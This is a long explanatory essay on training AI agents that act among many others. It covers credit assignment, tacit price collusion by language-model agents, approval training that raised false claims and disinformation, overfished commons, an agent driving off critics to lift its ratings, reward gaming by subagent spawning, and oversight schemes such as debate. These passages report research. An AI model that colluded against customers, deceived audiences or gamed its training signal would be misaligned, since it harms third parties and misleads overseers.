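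Liability is less certain when agents cause the harm. Hammond and colleagues point out that the developer and the user may both escape liability if neither intended the harm or could reasonably have expected it. When several agents are involved, a court also has to divide the responsibility, which Hammond and colleagues suggest existing rules on joint liability could help with. A fine may also arrive two years after the owner rated the order, which makes it a delayed effect too.

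The ten owners could instead sign a contract to place only ordinary orders. Even if two firms refused, the eight that signed would be better off, ending at −1 instead of −1.5. But each of the eight could still gain 3 points by breaking the contract, so someone has to check the orders.

Repeated dealing can work without a court. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, use a standard strategy from game theory in which everyone cooperates until someone breaks ranks, after which nobody cooperates again. In the ten-firm game, an owner whose assistant breaks ranks gains 3 points now and loses 1.5 in every later round. This is not worth it if

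$$3 \leq 1.5\,\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}$$

which holds when the discount factor $\gamma$ is at least two thirds. Firms that order every week and plan a year ahead pass this test easily. An agent trained on one order at a time does not learn from later retaliation unless the evaluator anticipates it. The firms must also be able to see who placed a rush order.

A single agent that served all ten firms and maximised their combined result would never place a rush order, because each rush order lowers the total by 1.5 points. This solution protects only the people the agent serves, even though it seems the most complete. If the agent also set the firms' prices, it would serve its users best by charging what a monopolist would.

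These remedies give good reason to think that selfish users don't have to lead to disaster. They work less well when victims can't identify the cause of a loss, or when the harm used to be too much work for anyone to inflict. For example, few restaurants needed a rule against booking every table in town when a person had to make the calls.

### Competing for customers, voters and followers

Competition can also reward an agent for behaviour its user never asked for. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two language models with 8 billion parameters each to win over an audience with sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for political candidates, and social media posts about news articles. El and Zou instructed the models to remain truthful.

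For each product, candidate or article, a model wrote two competing messages. GPT-4o-mini, playing 20 people with different biographies, chose between them. One training method, rejection fine-tuning, taught the model to imitate the message the majority preferred. Another, text feedback, also taught it to predict what the audience thought of each message. GPT-4o then checked for harmful content in messages about 1,024 new cases in each task.

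After text-feedback training, the models beat their original versions about 53 per cent of the time in sales, 54 per cent in elections and 55 per cent on social media. The improvement also held with real people in the one case that El and Zou tested. People who compared pairs of product descriptions preferred the trained Llama model's version in 520 of 925 comparisons.

The next table gives the percentage of messages that GPT-4o flagged before and after text-feedback training.

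| Harmful content | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False claims in sales pitches | 0.9 | 1.3 | 2.3 | 2.6 |
| Disinformation in campaign statements | 5.7 | 7.2 | 5.1 | 6.4 |
| Populist rhetoric in campaign statements | 26.7 | 29.9 | 23.0 | 25.0 |
| Encouragement of unsafe behaviour in posts | 1.6 | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| Disinformation in posts | 1.7 | 4.8 | 7.8 | 5.5 |

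Most of the changes are in the direction El and Zou feared, but many are small. Qwen's false sales claims rose by 40 per cent, but that is only from about 9 pitches to 13, which could be chance. Disinformation in its posts rose from about 17 to 49, which is much harder to attribute to chance. Llama's posts, however, became more accurate.

The results also depended on how El and Zou described the simulated audience. When they used age, income and education instead of biographies, populist rhetoric and false sales claims again became more common, but election disinformation did not change on average and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly. The experiment is fairly good evidence that training for popularity can make a model less honest, but not that it always does.

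A win rate is also relative. If both sellers train their models in the same way, each will again win about half the time, but customers will see any extra false claims from both. An honest seller who refuses to train loses sales, which is the same trap as in the ten-firm game.

### Sharing a lake

Language models have also had trouble sharing resources. Suppose a lake holds 100 tonnes of fish, and after each month's fishing the remaining stock doubles, up to a limit of 100 tonnes. Five agents can each take 10 tonnes a month indefinitely. If one of them takes 11, the remaining 49 tonnes grow to only 98, and the group has to catch 2 tonnes less the next month for the lake to recover. If all five share that reduction equally, the greedy agent ends up 0.6 tonnes ahead and each of the others 0.4 tonnes behind. The greedy agent's user would still approve of the extra tonne after waiting a month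 to see its full effect.

The best-known test of this kind is GovSim, from 2024. According to *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), agents in its fishing scenario choose their catches at the same time, then discuss what to do next. A run lasts up to twelve months but ends early if the fish die out. Other scenarios involve a shared pasture and industrial pollution. Hammond and colleagues report that even the most advanced of the 15 models in the original study kept the resource alive only 54 per cent of the time.

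That result is now historical, and selfishness was apparently not the main cause. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) attributes most of the failures to poor reasoning about the long-term consequences of taking too much, and cites later work in which agents did better when they explicitly considered future consequences. More capable models might therefore avoid many of these collapses. But better reasoning would not prevent the loss in the ten-firm game, because each assistant there already makes the best choice for its owner.

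*Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) compares agents' behaviour with what a planner in charge of everyone's use could achieve. This distinguishes cases in which the agents could have preserved the resource from those in which nobody could, which tests that only record whether the resource survives cannot do.

Rules can help when there is enough for everyone. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), five agents sharing a fishery could write and vote on their own rules, which the simulation put into effect. This raised the rate at which all five survived by 22.5 percentage points when fish were plentiful, but the advantage disappeared when the fishery could not feed all five.

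The experiments mainly measured how existing models behave in a shared environment, so they do not directly test training on users' ratings. They do show that putting several models together and letting them talk does not guarantee restraint.

### Keeping prices high

In a market, agents can cause harm by holding back from competing with each other. Economists' usual benchmark is the price sellers would set if they competed only once. Prices that stay above this benchmark benefit the sellers and harm their customers.

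Concern about pricing algorithms predates language models. In the 2020 study *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, simple reinforcement learning agents learned to charge more than the competitive price without communicating. They punished price cuts by charging low prices for a while, then gradually returned to high ones. There is also some real-world evidence from German petrol stations, many of which adopted pricing algorithms from 2017 onwards. Hammond and colleagues cite research that found margins rose 28 per cent where two stations competed. Keppo and colleagues note that margins rose only when all local competitors had adopted the algorithms.

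*Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) describes a similar experiment in which two language model agents set prices for competing firms over 300 periods. After each period, each agent received both prices and its own sales and profit. The agents' instructions were to maximise long-term profit and did not mention cooperation, and neither agent was told that its competitor was a computer. The agents quickly settled on prices above the competitive level. A later version of the paper reports the same pattern with GPT-5.2.

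Small changes to the instructions made a large difference. When the instructions repeated the emphasis on long-term profit, profits were close to monopoly levels. When they mentioned that lower prices could increase sales, prices were lower but still above the competitive level. To find out why, the researchers replaced an agent's reasoning partway through a run with a passage about avoiding a price war, and the agent then set higher prices. The firms' owners would have had no reason to complain about the agents' behavior.

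Keppo and colleagues tested how well such high prices persist in less uniform markets, using agents based on the open model DeepSeek-R1. They instructed a patient agent to maximise profit over a long period and a short-sighted agent to maximise it over a short period.

| Sellers | Price above competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two short-sighted agents | about 0% |
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
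| Two agents, one with less access to past prices | 7% |
| Two patient agents of different model sizes | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Differences in patience and information reduced prices considerably, and the price increase nearly disappeared with five sellers. Differences in model size had almost no effect, because the smaller model followed the larger one. Real markets often have many dissimilar sellers, so results from two identical agents probably exaggerate the danger there. They may be a better guide to a town with two petrol stations that use the same software.

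*How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) studied a market where high prices should be hard to sustain, because the products are identical and every customer buys from the cheapest seller. Most of the older learning algorithms tested ended up near the competitive price, though some took millions of periods. The language models' behaviour depended on how they were deployed. Agents that read the raw record of past prices and set a single price each period could keep prices high. Prices moved towards the competitive level when agents instead read a summary of past results and, every 25 periods, chose a range of prices and the probability of charging each.

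When Bichler and colleagues mixed different kinds of deployment, one agent sometimes set a high price and the other learned to undercut it slightly. The first then occasionally cut its price to win back customers, but both prices stayed above cost. An inspector who looked only at the model and its instructions could miss this, so the researchers recommend examining the whole deployment.

Customers' own agents may not protect them either. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes work by Affonso in which shopping platforms and sellers, without any agreement between them, learned strategies that together exploited the biases of AI shopping assistants and cost customers money.

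These experiments complicate the case for repeated dealing, because the same patience and threat of retaliation that can stop ten firms from delaying one another's orders can also stop two firms from lowering their prices. An agent that has learned to cooperate with other agents may be good or bad for the public, depending on whom the cooperation harms.

### Asking the people who bear the costs

Developers could also collect ratings from the third parties that a user's rating leaves out. The factory's other customers would rate rush orders, the supplier's staff would rate late payments, and the reward would combine their ratings with the owner's. Developers would not need to ask about every action, because a reward model can generalise from a sample.

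But the developer must first find out whom to ask. The victim of a late payment is obvious, but any of the other nine firms in the ten-firm game could have caused a delayed delivery, and a firm that receives its bearings late may never learn which order was responsible. Buyers who have only seen high prices don't know what they would have paid in a competitive market. Some of those affected, such as the next owner of a polluted site, may not be around to ask.

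Simulated third parties would be cheaper to consult than real ones, but El and Zou got different results when they changed how they described their simulated audience. A developer would have to check the simulation against real people, including people who are hard to reach.

The answers then need to be weighted by how much each firm gains or loses. Suppose a rush order is worth 6 points to one firm instead of 3, and each of the other nine still loses 0.5. The order benefits the group by 1.5 points, but nine of the ten owners would vote against it. A majority can also approve an order that harms the group, such as one that brings nine firms 0.1 points each while the tenth loses 5.

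Standard RLHF has a similar weakness when it pools comparisons from people who disagree. Hammond and colleagues cite a recent proof that RLHF then corresponds to the Borda count, a voting rule that gives an option one point for every option each voter ranks below it. With two options, this is a majority vote. The rule reflects how many people prefer something but doesn't directly measure how much they care.

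If the goal is the largest total, adding up everyone's gains and losses would give the right answer for both orders. Some philosophers would give more weight to people who are already badly off, and others look for principles that everyone could accept. Hammond and colleagues also cite critics who think combining preferences is the wrong approach.

Some losses arguably shouldn't count. If the trailer firm builds a better trailer, a rival loses customers and would rate the design badly. Competition is supposed to have this effect, and training on the rival's objection would protect the rival from having to improve. A developer therefore has to decide which harms people are entitled to complain about, and can't do that from feedback alone.

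People may also answer strategically once they know that their ratings affect the agent. In the example with the 6-point rush order, the other nine firms could each claim a loss of 1 point instead of the actual 0.5. The total would then seem to be −3, and the assistant would learn not to place an order that was worth placing. Paying the firms for the losses they report would encourage them to exaggerate more.

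Economists call a rule incentive-compatible if nobody can do better by lying. Under one such rule, anyone whose answer changes the decision pays the amount that everyone else loses as a result. If a firm that would really lose 0.5 points from the rush order claims a loss of 2.5 and thereby blocks it, the others lose a net benefit of 2 points. The firm must then pay 2 points to avoid a loss of 0.5, so lying leaves it worse off.

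The rule works in this example as long as the firms act alone. If two of them each claim a loss of 5 points, the order would still be blocked if either claim were removed, so neither firm has changed the decision and neither pays. The rule also requires real payments, and a supplier's warehouse worker is unlikely to risk money to answer a survey about purchase orders. Firms might have their own assistants answer instead, but those assistants could learn to exaggerate together, much as the pricing agents learned to keep prices high without communicating.

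## Why is it harder to train one agent among many?

Even if the developer could get honest ratings from everyone affected and combine them into one accurate score for the whole group, each agent would still have to learn what to do differently from a score that depends on what all the agents did. This requires working out which agent caused an outcome, a problem called credit assignment among agents, as well as which of that agent's actions mattered.

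### One score for the whole team

Imagine that the trailer firm uses separate assistants for purchasing, workshop scheduling, customer email and other jobs, and trains all of them on the firm's weekly score. What each assistant does varies from week to week, and this moves the score up or down by a random amount with a standard deviation of 10 points. The purchasing assistant has two ways of ordering, and the better one adds 5 points. If there are $N$ assistants and they vary independently, the score has a standard deviation of $10\sqrt{N}$. By the earlier formula for detecting a difference, the purchasing assistant needs about

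$$n \approx 16 \left(\frac{10\sqrt{N}}{5}\right)^2 = 64N$$

weeks of each way of ordering. With 2 assistants that is 128 weeks of each, or about five years in total. With 100 assistants it is 6,400 weeks of each, or about 246 years. All the assistants can learn from the same weeks, so the total grows in proportion to $N$ and no faster.

Kuba, Wen and colleagues (2021), in *Settling the Variance of Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, prove more generally that the extra noise in an agent's training signal grows linearly with the number of agents, and with the square of how much their choices affect the outcome. Yang and Liu (2026), in *Descent-Guided Policy Gradient for Scalable Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, measured this noise in a game where each agent sends one unit of demand to one of several resources and all agents share the penalty for congestion. The variance rose from 8.9 with 5 agents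 to about 5,700 with 1,500. They call this almost linear, although the variance grew about 640-fold while the number of agents grew 300-fold.

Learning can be harder still when the team succeeds only if every agent chooses correctly. If ten assistants each pick one of two actions at random, they will all pick correctly about once in 1,024 attempts. *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments* (2017) analyses a simple cooperative game with two actions per agent, in which the chance that one attempt moves training in the right direction falls exponentially with the number of agents. The variance of the training signal also falls as agents are added, so low variance doesn't mean that the agents are learning.

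### Subtracting what would have happened anyway

The difference reward, an idea from around 2001, compares the group's score with the score it would have had if one agent had done something standard instead:

$$D_i = G(z) - G(z_{-i}, c_i)$$

Here $z$ is everything the agents did, $G(z)$ is the group's score, and $(z_{-i}, c_i)$ is the same set of actions with agent $i$'s action replaced by a default $c_i$. Suppose the firm scores 60 this week and would have scored 55 if the purchasing assistant had repeated last week's order. The purchasing assistant's difference reward is then 5. A rude email from another assistant lowers both scores by the same amount, so the difference reward stays at 5.

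If the score is a plain sum of what each assistant contributes, the other assistants' contributions cancel out of $D_i$. Only the purchasing assistant's own variation is left, so the assistant needs about 64 weeks of each way of ordering, whether the firm has 2 assistants or 100. Agent $i$ can't influence the second term, so any action that raises $D_i$ raises the group's score by the same amount.

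In the game with ten firms and one bearing factory, each rush order lowers the firms' total by 1.5 points. If the default is an ordinary order, a rush order therefore earns a difference reward of −1.5, whatever the other nine firms do. Assistants trained on this reward would learn to place ordinary orders, even though each owner would rate a rush order higher.

The second term is hard to compute because nobody observes it. Yang and Liu note that computing it requires the reward function itself or a simulator. The firm would have to know how the week would have gone with another order, including what the supplier had in stock and how patient the customers were. The formula also keeps the other agents' actions fixed. That makes sense if all the agents act at the same moment, but a scheduling assistant that sees the order before planning would have planned a different week if the order had been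 different.

COMA (counterfactual multi-agent policy gradients), a method from 2018 that is now mainly of historical interest, replaced the simulator with a critic. The critic learns to predict the return from the situation $s$ and the actions of all the agents. COMA then compares an agent's action with the average over everything that agent might have done, while the other agents' actions stay the same:

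$$A_i = Q(s, a) - \sum_{a'_i} \pi_i(a'_i \mid s)\, Q(s, (a_{-i}, a'_i))$$

Suppose the purchasing assistant picks its usual supplier 70 per cent of the time and a cheap one 30 per cent. Given what the other assistants did, the critic predicts a score of 50 with the usual supplier and 40 with the cheap one. The weighted average is 47, so the usual supplier gets +3 and the cheap one −7.

Kuba and colleagues show that COMA's comparison reduces the noise from other agents but leaves the noise from the agent's own experimenting. Yang and Liu write that under COMA and similar methods, the noise from other agents still grows as agents are added. Both claims can hold because Kuba and colleagues' 2021 analysis assumes a critic that gives exact values, while a real critic has to learn them from the same noisy shared scores. COMA also has to sum over every possible action, which is feasible for a game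 with a few moves but impossible for an agent whose action is a whole email.

Engineers can avoid much of the noise if they already know what a well-run system looks like. Yang and Liu use a standard model to calculate an efficient state, such as a balanced load across servers, and give each agent extra credit for moving the part of the system it affects towards that state. In a simulated computing centre with ten agents, their method scored −9.7, while two standard methods scored about −29 after training two and a half times as long. Their method still worked with 1,500 agents, which took about 35 minutes to train on a laptop.

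Those agents were small neural networks that assigned jobs to servers or adjusted power stations. The trailer firm could probably calculate efficient stock levels too, but it has no formula for efficient relations with its suppliers.

### The other agents are learning too

So far the other assistants have varied at random around a fixed way of working. In practice, training changes all of them. For each agent in a team, the other agents are part of the environment, so the rules of that environment change over time. Researchers call such an environment non-stationary.

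Suppose a slow but cheap supplier raises the firm's score by 3 points when the sales assistant has promised delivery in ten days, and lowers the score by 6 points when the promise was five days. While the sales assistant promises ten days 90 per cent of the time, the slow supplier is worth $0.9 \times 3 - 0.1 \times 6 = 2.1$ points on average. Then the sales assistant learns that customers like quick delivery and starts promising five days half the time, so the slow supplier is now worth −1.5 points on average. The feedback that the purchasing assistant collected was all accurate, but relying on it now would lead the assistant to choose the wrong supplier. Noise makes this worse because the agent needs longer to collect enough feedback, and the other agents change more in that time.

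Agents can also go wrong when they all act on correct credit at the same time. Say the purchasing and workshop assistants can both order bearings. The firm needs one batch, which is worth 10 points, and each batch costs 2. If both assistants order, the firm scores 6. If only one had ordered, the firm would have scored 8, so each gets a difference reward of −2 and learns not to order. When neither orders, the firm has no bearings and scores 0. An order from either one would have added 8, so both learn to order again. Small updates and some randomness will usually break this cycle, but the firm may do badly for several weeks first.

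Developers can update one agent at a time while the others stay fixed. This gives each agent a stable environment to learn in, but the agents have to take turns, which is slow in a large team. Developers can also ignore the fact that the other agents are changing and have each agent treat them as part of its environment. According to Kuba and colleagues, this approach has poor theoretical guarantees but works very well on some tasks.

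### Changing who gives the ratings

An agent can also change its environment by itself, including the people who will judge it later. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike called this auto-induced distributional shift in a 2020 paper on hidden incentives. Their main example was a content recommendation system. The content it shows can change users' tastes or drive some users away, so its later results come from a different audience.

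The trailer firm could have this problem if it asked suppliers to rate its purchasing assistant. Suppose 60 suppliers give it 8 out of 10 and 40 give it 3, for an average of 6. The assistant keeps paying late, and 30 of the unhappy suppliers stop dealing with the firm. The average among the remaining 70 rises to about 7.3, although the assistant treats nobody any better. A developer who looked only at the average would think the assistant had improved.

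Whether training rewards the agent for driving people away depends on how the developer sets it up. If each update uses only the ratings of the latest actions, those actions gain nothing when unhappy suppliers leave next month. But if the developer runs several versions of the assistant for half a year and keeps the one with the highest average rating at the end, this selects for versions that drive away their critics. In the 2020 paper's toy experiments, adding an outer level of training of this kind could make a system start to exploit such changes in the population. The researchers removed the effect by regularly moving the learners between separate environments, so that a learner was rarely judged on a population it had shaped.

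With two hundred similar assistants, the suppliers have fewer places to go. Some will close, and closed suppliers don't answer surveys.

### Training teams of language models

Researchers have applied these ideas to teams of language models since about 2025. The simplest approach gives every agent the team's score, as if the team were a single GRPO attempt. Zhang's survey of 84 works, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), lists free-riding among the resulting failures, because an agent that contributes almost nothing gets the same credit as the others. Some newer methods estimate each agent's contribution by comparing how different combinations of agents perform. Others, according to Zhang's earlier survey of credit assignment, have a language model read the whole conversation and assess each agent in words.

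Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Trace Is the State*, calculate the missing counterfactual by running it. If agents communicate only through text and the software records everything they read, it can restore the team to any earlier point. Their method, C3, works like this:

1. The team completes a task while the software records every message.
2. The software goes back to one message and has the same agent write alternatives to it.
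3. The rest of the team continues from each alternative to the end, often several times.
4. Each alternative earns its average final score minus the average for the other alternatives.

They trained a two-agent team in which one agent plans how to solve a mathematics problem and the other solves it. For each problem, the planner wrote two plans and the solver made four attempts at each. If plan A led to three correct answers and plan B to one, the planner would receive a reward of $0.75 - 0.25 = 0.5$ for A and −0.5 for B. Reusing each plan for four attempts takes 10 messages in total, while eight separate runs would take 16.

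The table shows the percentage of problems that the trained teams solved.

| Source of credit | MATH500 | AIME 2025 | CMATH | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned critic | 69.3 | 3.3 | 95.3 | 92.9 |
| One score for the whole run | 74.5 | 5.3 | 96.1 | 93.4 |
| C3 | 82.8 | 8.0 | 96.3 | 93.4 |

C3 helped a lot on MATH500 and hardly at all on the two easier tests. AIME has only 30 problems. The agents had to keep their answers under 512 tokens. When the researchers allowed 2,048 tokens and used a partly different set of tests, C3 improved on the untrained team by an average of 2.3 points, compared with 1.2 for the learned critic. This second comparison is weaker evidence because they trained only one model per method.

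Chen and colleagues also tested longer chains of agents. They split the continuations of each alternative first message into two halves and checked whether both halves ranked the alternatives in the same order. The rank correlation was 0.64 with 2 agents, 0.16 with 3, 0.15 with 5 and 0.01 with 10, so the credit in the longest chain was practically random. Between the shortest and longest chains, the noise roughly doubled, but the true differences between alternatives shrank to about a twenty-fifth. In the chain of ten, the wording of the first message made very little difference to the final answer.

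Some methods estimate an agent's contribution by replacing its message with an empty one. This is a difference reward with silence as the default. Chen and colleagues prove that it can give the message the wrong amount of credit, because the agents downstream then read an empty message, which they would normally never see. The error is the same for every alternative the agent might have written, so it doesn't change which one gets the most credit, but it does distort comparisons of credit between agents.

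*COSAC* (2026) avoids extra runs by estimating each agent's contribution from runs the team has already made. It was tested on only ten science questions, with a team of four very small models that answered in turn, each reading the answers before its own. When the team was rewarded for agreeing on the correct answer, its final score was 0.91, compared with 0.84 for a method based on GRPO. When the reward depended on individual correctness, the GRPO method's average was slightly higher, but the difference was within the margin of error. That fits the theory, since agents that are already scored separately have less need for credit assignment.

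*From Delegation to Coordination* (Wu, Liu et al., 2026) studies a more realistic kind of team, in which a main agent researches a question on the web and sends subagents to investigate parts of it. When the agents share credit, training rewards every agent in a successful run, including a subagent whose false report the main agent ignored, and penalises every agent in a failed run, including one that found the crucial document.

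To correct this, a language model judges each report as helpful, neutral or harmful. A helpful report can't receive negative credit and a harmful one can't receive positive credit, so both of these subagents would get 0. Neutral reports keep the team's credit. On BrowseComp, a test of difficult web searches, this raised accuracy by 2.5 percentage points over shared credit and shortened the longest sequence of steps that had to run one after another by 24.5 per cent.

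The judge has the correct answer when it grades the reports, so the method needs tasks with known answers. It also assesses whether each report was accurate and relevant, but doesn't estimate how much the report changed the result. A developer could give such a judge the trailer firm's weekly score, but there is no answer key for how the firm should have spent the week.

It is even harder to assign credit for the main agent's decision to use a subagent at all. A successful run doesn't show whether the team would have succeeded without the subagent, and Zhang points out that ordinary training records don't include the same run with the opposite decision. The AI company Moonshot trained the main agent of its Kimi K2.5 model with two additional rewards, one for working in parallel and one for subagents that finished their tasks, and reduced both to zero as training went on. If it had kept the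 reward for parallel work, the main agent could have earned it by creating subagents that did nothing useful.

Wu and colleagues note that Moonshot kept the subagents fixed while it trained the main agent. This means the main agent doesn't have to adjust to subagents that keep changing, but the subagents can't adapt to the main agent either. If the updated model later plays both roles, the main agent will be working with subagents it didn't train with.

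### From teams to populations

Most of these experiments involved two to ten agents. Moonshot reports that Kimi K2.5 could direct up to 100 subagents over 1,500 steps, and its successor 300 subagents over 4,000 steps. Zhang treats these as company figures that nobody has independently reproduced. The larger figures describe the product and may not describe its training. Anthropic has reported that sixteen copies of Claude built a C compiler together, but not whether it trained them to cooperate.

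The two hundred trailer firms from the first section, each with its own assistant, are already close to that size. A research team has one developer, one score and one complete record, and it can start the same task again. The firms' assistants, however, may come from several developers and serve owners with conflicting interests, and nobody computes a common score for them. Nobody can restore a real supplier to an earlier state either, so the method of Chen and colleagues comes with no guarantee in this setting.

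The argument about noise does carry over, since it applies to any kind of agent. But it depends on the agents varying independently, and assistants built on the same model and reading the same news probably won't. If the weekly effects of any two of the firm's 100 assistants have a correlation of just 0.1, the variance of the total is almost 11 times as large. The purchasing assistant then needs to try each way of ordering for about 70,000 weeks, up from 6,400.

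Using the same model also helps, because when 100 copies of one policy face the same choice, the developer needs only one answer and can average the evidence from all the copies. If the copies vary their choices independently, averaging completely cancels the growth in noise. A developer could create this variation by making the copies experiment at random. Owners might accept that for the wording of an email, but they are less likely to accept it for the choice of a supplier.

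### Feedback scattered across many logs

Everything above assumed that somebody could measure the group's outcome, but developers often get a separate log of feedback for each agent. Suppose a firm sells a trailer for 200 euros more than it costs to build. The sales assistant gives a hesitant customer an 80-euro discount, the delivery assistant waives a 70-euro fee after a short delay, and the support assistant refunds 90 euros for a scratch. Each concession is smaller than the profit and pleases the customer, so three evaluators, each reading one assistant's log, approve all of them. Together the concessions total 240 euros, so the firm loses 40 euros on the sale. Training on these approvals then makes all three assistants more generous.

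An evaluator who matched the three logs by order number would see the loss immediately. But developers often deliberately split the records, because an agent works better when it doesn't have to read everything the other agents did. In Wu and colleagues' teams of research agents, a subagent's searches stay in its own context and only a short report goes back to the main agent. To rate the team properly, an evaluator needs the searches as well as the reports. Zhang proposes a common format for recording a team's work, including who started each agent, what the agents sent each other and how they combined the results.

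Some harms are too rare to detect in any single log. Suppose a new version of the purchasing assistant raises the share of orders that end in a dispute from 2 to 3 per cent. A firm with 100 orders would expect three disputes instead of two, but under the old version it would have had three or more about a third of the time, so its owner has no reason to lower the rating. Across 200 such firms, disputes would rise from about 400 to about 600, far more than chance would explain. Someone would have to combine the firms' records to notice the increase, but the firms are competitors with good reasons to keep their orders and disputes private.

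## Can AI assistants help people judge what they cannot judge alone?

Even if two hundred firms agreed to share their purchasing records, no person could read them all. AI assistants could, and the 2018 papers on iterated amplification and reward modelling both propose using them to help evaluators. This is promising when the answer is in the records, but it is less clear how assistants would help evaluators judge effects that haven't happened yet.

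### Splitting a question into easier ones

In iterated amplification, a person and several copies of an AI model answer a question together, and the model then learns to give their joint answer by itself. Christiano and colleagues describe the process for a person $H$ and a model $X$:

1. The person receives a hard question and asks a smaller one that would help to answer it.
2. A copy of the current model answers the smaller question. The person repeats this a fixed number of times, choosing each new question in light of the answers so far.
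3. The person combines the answers into an answer to the original question.
4. The model trains on the original question and the combined answer, so that it learns to answer such questions in one go.
5. The person starts again with the improved model.

The model's first answers are random, so the person gets no help and can answer only easy questions. Once the model has learned to answer those, the person can use its help to answer slightly harder ones, and the process repeats with harder questions. If the person splits each question into three, five levels of splitting produce 243 small questions, but nobody has to work through them all at once. If all goes well, the final model gives roughly the answer that a very large team of people would have given.

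To save the person's time, a second model learns to imitate how they split questions and combine answers, and it produces examples for training the main model. The main model has to learn what a good answer is from the person's choices, because there is no outside score to learn from.

Christiano and colleagues tested the method on five artificial tasks. In one, the model had to find the shortest route between two points in a network with 64 points and 128 one-way links. In another, it had to find where an item ends up after many repetitions of the same shuffle. To find its position after 40 shuffles, one can ask where it is after 20, then where an item in that position would be after another 20. The other three tasks were to follow a chain of definitions, add up the values that match a pattern, and find the label attached to a group of connected points.

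A hand-coded program replaced the person. Ordinary training on correct answers needed tens of millions of examples. Amplification solved the tasks almost as quickly with 6,000 to 24,000 examples of how to split a question, depending on the task, but it needed about twice as much computation per question.

The experiments show that a model can learn in this way without an outside score. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that the results don't show people can split up real questions, because the program already had a method for dividing each task. The program also received the correct answer to every basic factual question, such as whether a link joined two points, but the owner of the trailer firm can't look up whether a bearing will fail in week twenty.

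### Assistants that help with ratings

Recursive reward modelling applies the same idea to ratings. A person trains a first agent on a task they can judge. That agent then helps the person rate a second agent on a harder task, the second helps rate a third, and so on.

Leike and colleagues give the example of training an agent to write a fantasy novel. The user would have to read a whole novel for every rating, which is slow and expensive. Assistants could instead summarise the plot, check the grammar, describe how the characters develop and assess the prose. Each of these tasks is easier than writing a novel, and most educated people could do it, so the user can train the assistants with ordinary feedback.

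The list of things the assistants check has to be exhaustive. If no assistant checks whether a story's ending fits its beginning, the agent may write endings that don't fit, much as the recommender system in the second section sacrificed every attribute that its objective left out. Leike and colleagues suggest having one agent propose a list and another look for omissions. They also suggest judging the list by real-world outcomes, but for delayed effects that would again mean a long wait.

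They leave open whether errors accumulate from one agent to the next. Suppose each new agent adds an error of 2 points to the ratings and also passes on a multiple $c$ of the error it inherited:

$$e_k = 2 + c\,e_{k-1}$$

If $c$ is 0.5, the error never exceeds 4 points, however many agents there are, but if $c$ is 1.5, it reaches 26 points with the fifth agent. Leike and colleagues hope to keep errors small by using several agents at each level or by training agents to look for mistakes.

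### Debate

In debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, two AI models take turns making short statements about a question, and a person decides which model made the most true and useful ones. The game is zero-sum, and both models improve by playing against copies of themselves. The hope is that lying is harder than telling the truth, because an opponent can point to a flaw that the judge can check. If one model praises a supply contract and the other replies that clause 14 doubles the price after three months, the owner only has to read clause 14. Leike and colleagues ask whether this still works for statements that are hard to check, and whether people can judge models that are much more persuasive than they are.

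### Too complex, hidden or still in the future

Besides the new gene in an ecosystem, Leike and colleagues give machine code and a corporate network as examples of outcomes that people can't evaluate directly. These are hard to evaluate for different reasons. Machine code is too complex for most evaluators, but all of it is available to read, so assistants can divide it up and explain it. Other outcomes have already happened but are hidden from the evaluator, and assistants can help only if someone gives them access. Outcomes that are still in the future can't be observed, so the best anyone can do is forecast them.

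Suppose a company wants to release insects with a gene that protects them from a virus. Evaluating this plan could involve all three difficulties. Thousands of papers may be relevant, and a team of assistants could read them all even though one person could not. The company may also have run unpublished trials, and an evaluator would need access to the results. Nobody can observe today how far the gene will have spread in twenty years.

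With amplification, a person would ask how many insects die of the virus, which other species compete with them for food, and how many more offspring the gene's carriers will have. Recursive reward modelling would provide trained assistants for each question. In a debate, one model would argue that the release is safe and the other that it isn't. Any of these methods might show that the outcome depends mainly on how many more offspring the carriers have.

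In a simple model of natural selection, the ratio of carriers to other insects is multiplied by $1 + s$ each generation, where $s$ is this advantage. If one insect in 1,000 carries the gene at first and there are ten generations a year, then after twenty years about 0.7 per cent carry it with a 1 per cent advantage, and about 95 per cent with a 5 per cent advantage.

Knowing that the decision depends on one number is useful, but if nobody has measured that number, people cannot find it by asking questions or arguing. A laboratory measurement might not hold in the wild, where the virus and the competing species will also change.

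Christiano and colleagues discuss a similar case, a choice between two designs for a public transport system. They note that evidence about a system's long-term health comes with a ten-year delay. They would split the choice into questions about usefulness, cost and risk, then into smaller ones, such as how many passengers travel now and how much comparable projects cost. Some of these concern known facts, but others, such as how often the new system will break down, still require forecasts.

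### Evaluating one purchasing policy

Suppose the trailer firm's assistant proposes that, for two years, the firm buy all its wheel bearings from the cheap supplier and pay every bill sixty days late. The owner has to rate the proposal and can use other AI models to help.

She first wants to know whether the cheap supplier really charges less. The firm's records contain 1,200 past orders, with different discounts and delivery fees. Reading them at five minutes each would take her 100 hours. Twenty copies of a model could read 60 orders each and add up the costs, and she could check a few of their results. Debate would also work well, because a critic that found an overcharge could cite the invoice.

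She also needs to know what her purchasing assistant has promised the supplier. If the assistant made a two-year commitment by email, a model with access to the emails can find it. If it made the commitment in an unrecorded phone call, having more copies of the model read the same records won't help. In a debate, one model could claim that a promise exists and the other could deny it, and the owner couldn't tell which was right without asking the supplier.

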